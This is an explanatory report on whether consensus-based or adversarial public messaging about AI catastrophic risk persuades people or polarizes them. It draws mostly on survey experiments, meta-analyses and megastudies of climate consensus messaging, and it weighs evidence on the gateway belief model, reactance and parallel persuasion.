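# Does adversarial or consensus-based messaging about AI risk persuade or polarize?

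## What would count as persuading, and what as polarizing?

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 review of the science by an international group of experts, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find it implausible, while others think it likely enough, given how bad it would be, to deserve attention now. People on both sides try to win over the public. Political scientists and psychologists have spent decades measuring how such attempts affect opinion, though mostly on other subjects, such as climate change, vaccines and taxes.

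Public opinion matters for policy because most proposed remedies, such as mandatory testing of new systems, need laws, and elected officials watch what voters will accept. A recent example concerns data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, rather than catastrophe. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in the United States in November 2026. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had both grown more skeptical of data centers as the vote approached. A campaign adviser thought they were responding to public resistance, though he hadn't seen their internal polling.

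But a Republican pollster in the same discussion put AI last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. That figure measures salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with others, rather than what they think about it. Half of voters can say AI is moving too fast, as *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in September, even if hardly any of them vote on it. A campaign could therefore change what people think about AI risk without making the issue more important to them.

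### Three kinds of message

A consensus message is a statement that most or nearly all relevant experts agree on something, often with a percentage. An invented example is "Nine in ten AI researchers agree that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe."

An adversarial message attacks, blames or ridicules an opponent, as in "Greedy tech billionaires are gambling with your children's lives, and only a fool would trust them." People who think AI risk is nonsense can use the same style against those who worry about it.

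A party cue is information about where a party or its leaders stand, which voters can use to form their own view. An example is "Republican leaders back the bill to limit the most powerful AI systems, and Democratic leaders oppose it," which gives no reason to support or oppose the bill. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, a book-length study of persuasion experiments, Coppock (2021) therefore distinguishes party cues from what he calls persuasive information, meaning facts and arguments that push in a particular direction. News that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support among Republican voters and lowers it among Democratic ones, so we can't judge a cue's success by whether it moves opinion in one particular direction.

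Real messages mix these types. A senator who attacks AI companies in a speech also tells voters where one member of a party stands. Consensus messages are also somewhat hard to classify, because they report a group's position without its reasons. But a listener can reasonably treat agreement among experts as evidence about the world, provided the listener sees them as experts and not as another political camp.

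### Why a poll is not enough

A poll taken at one time can't by itself show whether a message changed people's minds. Suppose a poll finds that people who have heard about expert warnings are more worried about AI than people who haven't. The warnings may have worried them. But worried people may also read more about AI and so come across more warnings, or people who follow the news closely may both worry more and hear more warnings. Repeating the poll after a campaign doesn't settle the matter, because an accident or a lawsuit in the same month could have moved opinion instead. Asking people what changed their minds doesn't help much either. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide for researchers, warns that their answers may be neither accurate nor truthful.

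A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning some respondents to read a message (the treatment group) and others to read nothing or something unrelated (the control group). Everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, party, education and how worried they already were. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference. To test a party cue, researchers describe the same policy to everyone and tell only some respondents which politician backs it.

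*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard study, reports identical surveys taken before and after an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development ends in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while among self-described experts none raised them and 20% lowered them. Something that evening probably changed people's views, since outside news seldom changes so much in a few hours. But no comparable group attended a different event, so the surveys can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the mood in the room or a sense of which answer the organizers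 hoped for. The attendees had also chosen to come, and their first estimates were already high compared with earlier surveys of the public and of experts.

Survey experiments have their own weakness because respondents have to look at the message. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, measured how much this matters. In March 2007 they gave randomly chosen Americans a short passage saying that the trust fund of Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, would run out in 2018. In April the program's trustees made a real announcement with much the same content, and the researchers surveyed people again. They repeated the comparison in 2008 with a new citizenship test. The passages in the surveys raised knowledge and changed attitudes, but the real announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole. The announcements did affect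 people who had probably seen the news coverage, though the effects were smaller than in the surveys and sometimes went in the opposite direction. An experimental result is therefore best read as the effect on people who take in the message, who may be a small minority of the public in a national campaign.

EGAP notes that an experiment may also find no effect from a message that once worked. This can happen if most respondents encountered the message in the news before the survey began, because the control group has then in effect had the treatment too.

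### Moving people and moving them apart

*A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) uses a standard definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, where that person has some freedom to resist. A narrower definition is easier to use when reading experiments: persuasion is a change in average opinion toward the message's position, caused by the message. Issue polarization is a widening gap between the opinions of groups, here mostly parties, on an issue. A message can cause either one alone or both at once.

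Imagine an experiment with two parties of equal size. In the control group, 70% of party A and 60% of party B support a law to slow the most powerful AI systems. The table gives three possible results among people who read a message in favor of the law. All the figures are invented.

| Support for the law | Party A | Party B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 70% | 60% | 65% | 10 points |
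| Both parties move equally | 74% | 64% | 69% | 10 points |
| Both move, A moves more | 78% | 62% | 70% | 16 points |
| The parties move in opposite directions | 76% | 56% | 66% | 20 points |

When both parties move equally, the average rises by 4 points and the gap stays at 10, which is persuasion without polarization. When they move in opposite directions, the average still rises by 1 point but the gap doubles, so reporting the average alone would hide the polarization. Party B's fall is a backfire, meaning that some people who receive the message move against it. Polarization is easy to overlook when A moves more than B, because nobody turns against the message and the average gain is the largest in the table, but the parties still end up further apart.

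This uneven pattern appears in an experiment by Coppock and two colleagues. They had some people read a newspaper article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, in favor of a flat income tax, and compared them with people who read nothing. Among 860 online workers, the article moved Republicans 1.13 points toward the flat tax on a seven-point scale of support, and Democrats 0.54 points. Coppock counts this as parallel movement because both parties moved in the same direction by broadly similar amounts. The result supports his main point, that arguments don't make opponents dig in. But Republicans had started more than a point higher, so the gap between the parties grew by about 0.6 points. That increase is more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. In a second sample, of 518 policy professionals, Republicans moved 0.52 points and Democrats 0.29, a difference well within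 chance.

Detecting a change in the gap takes a much bigger experiment than detecting a change in the average. Say the imaginary experiment has 2,000 respondents, half in each party, and half of each party reads the message. The usual 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way on the average effect but about 8 on the change in the gap, because the researcher is subtracting one party's uncertain effect from the other's. Cutting that 8 to 4 would take four times as many respondents. So when a study finds persuasion and "no evidence of polarization", the number of respondents in each party is worth checking.

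Polls taken over many years can show a widening gap between the parties on AI even if nobody has changed their mind about it. This can happen through partisan sorting, which *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) describes as voters lining up their party with views they already hold. For example, people who worry about AI might drift into one party and people who don't into the other.

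Affective polarization is growing dislike between political groups, whatever they think about the issue. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate the other side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* also asked how far respondents agreed that people on the other side were "stupid" or "mean". An adversarial message about AI might leave both parties' views of an AI law unchanged but lower their thermometer ratings of each other. An experiment that asked only about the law would miss this effect.

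Reactance is people's resistance to a message that seems to threaten their freedom to choose. In *When Visual Communication Backfires*, Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025) treat it as a mixture of anger and critical thoughts. Surveys measure it with statements such as "This message makes me feel annoyed", an item from *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*. People can resent a message and still move a little toward it, so annoyance alone doesn't prove a backfire. In two experiments with 240 and 259 participants, Bünzli and colleagues varied the pictures in climate appeals, for instance by showing an angry face instead of a happy one. The harsher pictures raised reactance and lowered persuasion. But the experiments compared harsher appeals with milder ones, so the harsher ones may have persuaded less without turning anyone against the cause.

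### How big is an effect?

Experiments use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into an effect size, written d or g. This is the difference between the treated and untreated groups, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Coppock estimates that an article, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding typically has an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation, or five percentage points.

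Furukawa and Leucht (2011), in *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d*, explain how to get from one unit to the other. Their subject is drug trials, but the arithmetic carries over to opinion. Picture support for the law as a position on a continuous scale, with people spread along it in the bell shape of a normal distribution. Everyone above some cut-off answers "yes" in a survey. A message with effect size d shifts the whole bell by d standard deviations, and the people it carries over the cut-off are the new supporters. If p is the share who agree without the message, then

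new share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its average, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. Take p = 80% and d = 0.12. Eighty percent support puts the cut-off 0.84 standard deviations below the average person. The message widens that distance to 0.96, which corresponds to 83% support, a gain of 3 points. Starting from 50%, the same message gains 5.

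| Already agree | Gain with d = 0.12 | Gain with d = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 21 points |
| 80% | 3 points | 12 points |
| 90% | 2 points | 7 points |

Both values of d come from research on consensus messages. The average effect on what people think scientists believe is 0.55, and the effect on what people believe themselves is 0.12. The method assumes that opinions follow a bell curve, but real opinions can be more clustered. Furukawa and Leucht checked the method against patient data from ten trials of antipsychotic drugs, and its estimate fell within the margin of error of the observed result in 35 of 36 comparisons. A rival method, which gives the same answer for each d regardless of the starting level, did so in 20.

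The shrinking gains down each column are a ceiling effect. When most people already agree, few are left to win over, and most supporters are so far above the cut-off that a message in the same direction doesn't change their answer to a pollster. Psychology may also contribute. Druckman reports that strongly held attitudes are generally harder to shift, though the evidence is mixed, and people who still reject a popular view may well be the ones who feel strongly about it. A message against the law has more people to win over. From 80% support, an effect of 0.55 against the law would lower support by 19 points, while an equally strong message in its favor would raise it by 12.

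Ceilings can also make a message seem to have brought the parties together. Suppose 90% of one party and 50% of the other support the law, and a message with an effect of 0.55 works equally well on both. Support rises to 97% and 71%, and the gap falls from 40 points to 26. The gap narrows because the skeptical party had more people just below the cut-off for supporting the law, but a reader might conclude that the message had worked better on that party.

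The choice of question therefore strongly affects how persuasive a message appears. At the Harvard event, the share of attendees who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a change of two or three people out of 89. The same people's median estimate of the risk started much further below its maximum and rose by 20 points.

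## Does telling people that scientists agree change their minds?

Most research on consensus messages concerns climate change. At least 97% of the peer-reviewed work on the subject agrees that human activity is changing the climate. A person's guess at this figure is called their perceived consensus, and it is usually much lower. In recent surveys of six European countries, average guesses ranged from 65% in the United Kingdom to 71% in Ireland (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*). A short message with the correct figure therefore gives most people new information.

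### The gateway belief model

Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the best-known account of what happens next, the gateway belief model, in 2015. It has three steps:

1. Someone reads that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and raises their estimate of how many scientists agree.
2. Because they now think more experts agree, they become more convinced that climate change is real and human-caused, and more worried about it.
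3. Because they are more convinced and more worried, they support public action against it more strongly.

Perceived consensus is the "gateway" because the other changes depend on it. The message doesn't mention any policy, so the model predicts that the message affects policy support only through beliefs and worry. Kahan, a critic, argued that the message in a 2015 experiment by van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach didn't significantly change the model's main variables. They replied that it had changed key beliefs directly and support for action indirectly, and they reported a large replication.

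Surveys fit the model, since people who think more scientists agree also tend to believe in climate change, worry about it and favor action. But people who already accept climate change may assume that scientists do too. To test whether messages change perceived consensus, Kerr and Wilson ran an experiment with 696 psychology students in New Zealand (*Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, 2018). The students estimated how many climate scientists think humans are changing the climate, and how many food scientists think genetically modified (GM) food is safe to eat. Each student then read either no message or one sentence that gave the level of agreement on one of the two issues as 97% or 63%. After a short science quiz, meant to separate the message from the questions, they gave their estimates again.

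| Message | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| 97% agree on climate change | 79% | 92% |
| 63% agree on climate change | 79% | 67% |
| No message, climate question | 80% | 80% |
| 97% agree that GM food is safe | 57% | 87% |
| 63% agree that GM food is safe | 64% | 64% |
| No message, GM question | 57% | 58% |

Students' estimates of scientific agreement moved up or down toward the number they had read, and hardly changed if they had read nothing. The 63% message on GM food had no effect because it matched what its readers already thought. This is good evidence that messages change perceived consensus on more than one issue.

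The test is also easy to pass, because students who read a message had to type the percentage back in, and Kerr and Wilson excluded those who got it wrong. Some of the others may have remembered the number without believing it. Most people's estimates also stay below the stated figure. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* reports two American experiments in which the most effective messages brought the average estimate to 89%, about 8 points short.

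### From estimates to beliefs

The same students also rated their own beliefs on a seven-point scale. Those who had read that 97% of food scientists consider GM food safe scored 4.37 on belief in its safety, against 4.02 in the control group, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. On climate change the scores were 5.47 and 5.44, so the message made almost no difference. The students had already accepted climate change quite firmly, and their estimates of scientific agreement had less room to rise than on GM food.

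Kerr and Wilson nevertheless counted the climate result as support for the model because of a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the message's effect on belief passes through perceived consensus. They estimated how much the message raised perceived consensus, then how strongly perceived consensus was associated with belief among students who received the same message and had the same starting estimate. Multiplying the two gave an indirect gain of 0.16 points on the climate scale and 0.39 on the GM scale.

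Random assignment determined who read the message but not who accepted it. Students who raised their estimates a lot may have been the ones who trusted scientists most, and they might have believed more firmly in climate change whatever they read. The 63% message partly avoids this problem. It lowered estimates of agreement on climate change by 11 points, but belief stayed at 5.44, the same as in the control group. This is only weak evidence against the model, because groups of 120 to 150 students are too small to reveal a slight drop in belief. Landrum and Slater note that critics have challenged the statistical methods behind the gateway belief model and the conclusions drawn from it.

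*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccines. On average, a single consensus message raised perceived consensus by g = 0.55 and people's own belief in the scientific claim by g = 0.12, roughly a fifth as much. The results for climate change and GM food were very similar. Rode and colleagues (2021) also found that the effect on perceived consensus was well supported and that the effects on other climate attitudes were less clear.

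Nearly all the climate experiments in that literature came from rich Western countries, mostly the United States. Većkalov and colleagues therefore recruited 10,527 people in 27 countries. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, another read this and a further statement, and a control group read neither. The table compares the group that read only the 97% message with the control group. Its last column uses Furukawa and Leucht's formula to show what each effect would mean for an opinion that half of people held beforehand.

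| Outcome | Effect size d | 95% interval | Gain from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 | 18 points |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 4 points |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 2 points |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 2 points |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 | 1 point |

The other message also said that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. Adding this did not increase belief, worry or support. Participants had already guessed the figure almost correctly, so there was little to correct, and Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% may also be too low to convince people.

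People on the political right raised their estimates of scientific agreement somewhat more than people on the left did, as did people who trusted climate scientists less or hadn't seen the message before. Većkalov and colleagues attribute the differences by ideology and trust mainly to lower starting estimates, which left more room to move. They call consensus messaging "non-polarizing" partly for this reason. But their comparisons by ideology only cover perceived consensus, and conservatives and liberals who come to agree on what scientists think can still disagree as much as before about policies such as a carbon tax.

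The samples also weren't representative. The researchers recruited whoever they could reach online, and 68% of participants had a university degree. Participants' average guess before the message was about 85%, far above the averages in the European surveys, so a less informed public might change its guess more.

### Why so little reaches policy

The effects shrink at every step of the model. In the 27-country test, belief in human causation rose about a fifth as much as perceived consensus did. Suppose that support for action, in turn, rises a fifth as much as belief. The effect of the message on support would then be

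0.47 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.02

which is what Većkalov and colleagues found. The second fifth is an assumption chosen for illustration, but it shows that a model can be right about how a message works while the message itself does almost nothing for policy.

It also helps explain why researchers still disagree about policy support. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.02 would take about 39,000 people in each group, but the 27-country test had about 3,500. Its result is compatible with both no effect and the tiny one that the model would predict. The Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab's *Gateway Belief Model* page lists a newer meta-analysis whose title states that highlighting scientific consensus increases support for public action on climate change. That could well be true even if one message raises support by less than a percentage point.

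The effect weakens at each step for ordinary reasons. The message gives people the answer to the question about perceived consensus. Their own beliefs about the climate also rest on years of news, conversation and politics, which one sentence doesn't erase. Support for a policy also depends on what it costs and whether people trust the government to run it. Someone can accept all of climate science and still oppose a fuel tax because they drive to work. Many of those who accept the science already support action, so the message adds nothing for them.

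Messages about what the general public thinks may have similar problems. Most people underestimate how many others support climate action, but correcting them may not lead them to do more, according to Milligan's *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (2026).

### Ten messages in one experiment

A small effect might still be worth having if other messages did worse. Separate studies are hard to compare because they use different questions and different participants. A megastudy avoids this problem by testing many messages at once against the same control group. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel et al., January 2026) did this with 13,544 Americans. The journal accepted the plan for this registered report in August 2023, before seeing any results, so its decision to publish didn't depend on whether the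 messages worked.

The team first ran five replications of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 people, and found limited evidence that the strategies persuaded anyone. For the main experiment, they chose the ten most-cited strategies in research on climate messaging. According to a summary of the megastudy on Fabio Giglietto's website, they drew these from 157 papers and let the original authors revise their messages, which should have given each strategy a fair chance. They asked about belief in climate change, concern, policy support and political intentions before and after the message, which makes small changes in each person's views easier to detect.

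Six of the ten messages changed several of these attitudes, but by only 1 to 4 percentage points. Consensus messages had the strongest effect on belief that the world has warmed over the past century, according to the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment's *How to talk about climate change across political divides*. Voelkel compared such messages to a physical therapy session rather than surgery, since they don't fix the problem for good.

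According to Giglietto's summary, the strongest consensus message, labeled "Scientific Consensus 2", raised belief in climate change by 3.12 points. That is about 14% of the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which implies a gap of about 22 points. The comparison only gives a sense of scale, because a message that moves both parties equally doesn't change the gap.

ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, a short notice about the study, reports that the most successful message combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates that undermine it. The warning may account for some of the 3 points. It also makes the message more adversarial, since it implies that someone is staging the fake debates.

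Other messages did best on other questions. According to the figures on Giglietto's site, an appeal to keep America's land pure raised concern most, by 2.47 points. A message presenting climate action as a way to preserve the American way of life raised political intentions most, by 3.67 points. A campaign that wants people to write to Congress may do better with a patriotic message than with the 97% figure.

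Voelkel and colleagues found little difference between the parties in how well the messages worked, although much advice on climate communication recommends separate messages for conservatives. According to the summary, 12 of 90 tests for a party difference were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce four or five, so some differences are probably real, but not many. More consistently, in 26 of 90 tests, the messages had a larger effect on people who were already concerned about climate change. Messages like these could leave the gap between the parties almost unchanged while widening the one between worried and unworried people within each party.

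No message increased participants' donations of real money to environmental groups. According to Giglietto's summary, Scientific Consensus 2, the message that raised belief most, lowered donations by 3.95 points. The article's abstract and Stanford's account mention only that no message raised donations, so they neither confirm nor rule out a fall. The fall could also be due to chance. Even if none of the ten messages had any real effect on donations, there would be a 40% probability that at least one would cross the usual 5% threshold without a correction for multiple tests. The absence of a gain is well established, but the fall needs to be replicated before anyone builds a theory on it. People might give less because they conclude that scientists have the problem under control, for example, but the published summary includes no test of that idea.

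### Gloom, purity and hope

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of an earlier tournament, which tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,508 participants in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* describes the participants in detail. The most effective message or exercise depended on the outcome measured. Writing a letter to a child of the next generation increased policy support the most, but none of the 11 increased the time and effort people put into a tree-planting task.

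The gloomy message is the most instructive one for anyone who wants to warn the public about a catastrophe. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that this message raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12%, more than any other message tested. But it reduced tree planting, and it lowered support for climate policy among people skeptical about climate change. An organization that judged its messages by how widely people shared them would have picked this one, reaching many people who already agreed but putting off some of those it most needed to persuade.

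In the same tournament, a message about the scientific consensus raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. The samples are too small to support a cultural explanation for this difference. An average country had about 945 participants, or about 80 in each group. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error for one message in one country is about 8 points either way. Across 63 countries, the largest and smallest results would differ a lot even if the true effect were the same everywhere. Većkalov and colleagues tested directly whether the message's effect on belief, worry and support for action differed between countries, and found evidence that it did not.

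The largest of the American experiments, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans and measured what they were prepared to do. None of the approaches was a simple statement of the 97% consensus. The closest cited support for climate action from nonpartisan experts and politicians from both parties. The most effective overall described campaigns that had won and the good feelings that come from joining in. It raised a combined measure of public advocacy, such as signing up for a newsletter or promising to attend a march, by 10 percentage points, and political advocacy by 6.

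These gains are much bigger than those in Voelkel's megastudy, but many of them are increases in what people promised in a survey. Even in the control group, 65% of people committed to attending climate marches, and few of them can have intended to go. Real donations are more convincing evidence. An appeal to keep America's natural treasures pure raised donations by 7% of the maximum amount, a clear result even with 17 approaches being tested. A similar appeal in Voelkel's experiment had raised concern but not donations. Goldwert's version took four or five minutes and included a writing exercise, which may explain the different result.

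Her team's results are also less reassuring about differences between the parties. Many of the approaches increased advocacy among Democrats, but most did little among Republicans, with the notable exception of the purity appeal. The sample included fewer Republicans (6,496, against 10,152 Democrats), so the study may have missed some real effects on them. Messages may also change both parties' opinions about equally but be more likely to get Democrats to act. The researchers detected no effects two weeks later, but only a quarter of the participants had come back.

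### Learning about the scientists

In the gateway belief model, agreement among scientists is information about the climate, but it may also be information about the scientists. If 97% of a profession give the same answer, they may all be good at their job or all be under the same pressure to conform. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) studied which conclusion a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans drew.

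Participants imagined surveys in which 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level they rated, from 0 to 100, their own belief and the skill and bias of scientists on both sides. Among the 847 people who received no other information, each additional point of consensus raised belief by 0.24 points on average. Participants in the 27-country test underestimated the consensus by about 12 points, so correcting them should raise belief by roughly 3 points (12 × 0.24). That is close to the gain reported for the best consensus message in Voelkel's megastudy. The match may be partly luck, since people answering hypothetical questions one after another can see what the researchers are varying.

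Higher consensus made people think the scientists who agreed were both more skilled and more biased. An estimated 45% of the total effect on belief came through these judgments, mostly through skill. The estimates in two further samples were 40% and 9%, so this share is quite uncertain. Responses also varied widely, and about a quarter of participants believed less in human-caused climate change as the consensus rose. Some of that may be noise from rating the same claim five times, but people's views of the scientists' skill and bias predicted their changes in belief better than demographic characteristics and general trust in university scientists did.

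If so, a campaign might gain by explaining why the experts deserve to be believed. Orchinik and colleagues gave some participants a paragraph on the long history and foundations of climate science, which raised belief by 2.4 points more than the consensus information alone. A paragraph on how scientific institutions keep bias in check had no clear effect on belief. In *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*, van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021) tested a more general lesson on over 1,500 Americans who held false beliefs. The lesson explained why scientific consensus is worth heeding and how to recognize it, and participants then read a news article that reported one. This corrected more false beliefs about genetically engineered food than the consensus information alone, but it may not have helped on climate change, where people have had decades to form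 a view of the scientists.

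## Does consensus messaging make opponents dig in, and does its effect last?

In Orchinik's experiment, about a quarter of participants believed less in human-caused climate change as the imagined share of agreeing scientists rose. If most people who react like this are conservatives, consensus messages could raise average belief and still drive the parties apart. The best-known argument that they do polarize the parties is in Dan Kahan's *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*.

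Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that one person's views on climate change make no difference to the climate but can make a big difference to how friends and colleagues treat that person. On the few issues where opinions have become signs of group loyalty, people therefore tend to reason their way to their own group's answer. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition. The Americans who do best on tests of scientific reasoning are the most divided over climate change, which he attributes to their skill at fitting evidence to their group's position.

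His evidence comes from answers to quiz questions, such as a standard American item that asks whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Among people with an average grasp of science, about 80% of the less religious answer "true", against about 30% of the more religious. The difference disappears if the question begins "According to the theory of evolution". Religious people know what the theory holds, so the original wording mostly measured which side they were on.

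Kahan then gave about 2,000 Americans a climate quiz in which most items began with words like "Climate scientists believe that". People on the left and right did about equally well. Even a conservative Republican with an average score had a better than 70% chance of knowing that climate scientists expect coastal flooding. Kahan reasons that if conservatives already know what scientists think, repeating it can't inform them. He argues that they instead hear "You and everyone who sees the world as you do are idiots", and that each repetition ties opinions on climate more tightly to political identity.

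The quiz supports a weaker conclusion. About 70% of conservative Republicans and 80% of liberal Democrats also wrongly thought that climate scientists expect global warming to cause more skin cancer. Kahan himself concludes that most people answered from a general sense that climate change is dangerous. They knew that scientists were worried but may not have known how close to unanimous they were. In 2020 polling, only about 20% of Americans thought that more than 90% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming.

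Kahan also cites evidence from outside the laboratory. Between 2003 and 2013, six studies reported high scientific agreement and the film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, yet the public became no more convinced that humans were changing the climate. Harris, Sildmäe and colleagues (2018), in *The potential power of experience in communications of expert consensus levels*, recount this argument and reply that belief has risen since 2010. In an essay that Curry (2015) reposted on her climate blog, Kahan concluded from a decade's experience that consensus messaging doesn't work.

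But that decade had no control group, and opponents of climate policy were running their own campaigns. Landrum and Slater, in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research*, add that partisan media may have kept the message from many of the people it was meant for. The flat trend is decent evidence that the publicity had no large effect on the country as a whole, but it doesn't show whether conservatives who heard the message moved away from it.

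### Irritation and opinion

A consensus message that sounds like an insult or an order should irritate people who doubt climate change, a response called reactance. Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski (2019) reported that consensus messaging did produce reactance, particularly among Republican and independent skeptics, and that it lowered the skeptics' support for climate policy. Sander van der Linden and other defenders of the gateway belief model repeated the test on a large national sample and reported that the message did not cause reactance (*Exposure to Scientific Consensus Does Not Cause Psychological Reactance*, 2019). Even so, conservatives in their data found the message more manipulative than liberals did, which Landrum and Slater consider consistent with reactance.

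Chinn and Hart (2021) tried to settle the matter by combining the two teams' procedures. People who read a consensus message reported more reactance than people who read nothing, and the increase came from Republicans. Van der Linden, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) replied in *The Effects of Consensus Messages and the Importance of a Pre-Test* that the difference between the parties was too small to be strong evidence. Consensus messages therefore seem likely to irritate Republicans, but probably not much.

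Whether the annoyance matters depends on the message's other effects. Suppose a message teaches a skeptic something that raises her support for a carbon tax by 3 points on a 100-point scale, but also annoys her enough to lower it by 2. The effect through annoyance is negative, as it was in the experiment by Ma and his colleagues, but her support still rises by 1 point. The published results of that experiment gave the effect through annoyance but not the total effect. They also share a weakness with the gateway belief model, because the people who got annoyed may have already disliked climate policy.

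An early draft of Coppock's book on persuasion gives an example with invented numbers. A conservative uncle argues for a border wall at Thanksgiving dinner in front of a progressive relative. Her liking for him drops from 90 to 8 on a 100-point scale. Her support for the wall drops from 2 to 1 because she now associates it even more with people like him. But some of what he said about security persuades her, and her support for other border spending rises from 20 to 25, though someone who saw only her face would have guessed that he hadn't persuaded her of anything.

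### Twenty experiments together

*Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) pooled 20 American experiments with 19,200 participants. Each experiment compared people who read a consensus message with people who read nothing about climate change. The outcomes were mostly belief in climate change, belief that humans cause it, perceived risk and support for policy. On average, the messages moved these attitudes by g = 0.09 in the intended direction. The table breaks this effect down by participants' politics, with 95% intervals in brackets, and compares it with the effects of other kinds of climate message.

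| | Consensus messages | Other climate messages |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.16) | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) |
| Moderates | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.14) | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.13) |
| Conservatives | 0.06 (−0.003 to 0.13) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |

The interval for conservatives extends only slightly below zero, so these data come close to ruling out a backfire among them on average. The data are much less informative about whether liberals move further. The estimated difference between liberals and conservatives is 0.05, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.12, so the true effect could be the same in both groups or several times larger among liberals. Rode and his colleagues acknowledge that 20 experiments give them little power to detect such differences. Voelkel's later megastudy also found little difference between the parties, which is reassuring.

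Even if the estimates in the table are exactly right, consensus messaging needn't widen the gap that pollsters see. If 90% of liberals and 30% of conservatives accepted human-caused climate change, then by Furukawa and Leucht's formula, an effect of 0.11 among liberals and one of 0.06 among conservatives would each add about 2 points, because fewer liberals are left to persuade.

Landrum and Slater note that individual experiments rarely, if ever, find that a consensus message significantly improves attitudes or policy support, a fact critics often cite. The small average effect also explains this. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.09 takes about 1,900 participants in each group, but the 20 pooled experiments had an average of 960 participants in total, so most were too small to detect it.

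Rode and colleagues estimate that the true effect on conservatives in a comparable new setting could lie between −0.06 and 0.19, so a slight backfire is possible in some places or with some wordings. Cook and Lewandowsky reported a backfire in 2016 among strong supporters of free markets. The studies that Rode and colleagues pooled all date from 2019 or earlier.

### Asking people first

Part of the dispute over reactance is about the pretest, the questions participants answer before they see the message. Drivers who pass a billboard haven't been asked for their opinion first, and being asked may change how people respond to the message. Someone who has just guessed 70% may be surprised to learn that the answer is 97%. Someone else may feel set up, or stick to the first answer to look consistent.

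The evidence is mixed on whether consensus messages work better when people first give their own estimate of the consensus (a pretest). *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* reports that they do. In a vaccine experiment described in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, the message raised perceived consensus by around 10 points with or without a pretest. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, a study of medicinal cannabis, found signs that the pretest did change the message's effect, and had to analyze people with and without a pretest separately.

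When asked a second time, their participants in all three conditions also agreed less that cannabis is an effective treatment. In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, Kahan reanalyzed the original gateway experiment and found a change in the opposite direction. Belief in climate change rose after the message, but it rose by the same amount in the control group. People's answers can change just because they are asked twice, so a before-and-after change means little unless it differs from the change in a control group.

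### Parallel movement

Coppock thinks the climate results follow a general rule he calls persuasion in parallel. When different groups see the same facts and arguments, they change their views in the same direction and by about the same amount, though they start from different positions. For example, arguments for immigration slightly raise support for it among both opponents and supporters, and arguments against it lower support in both groups.

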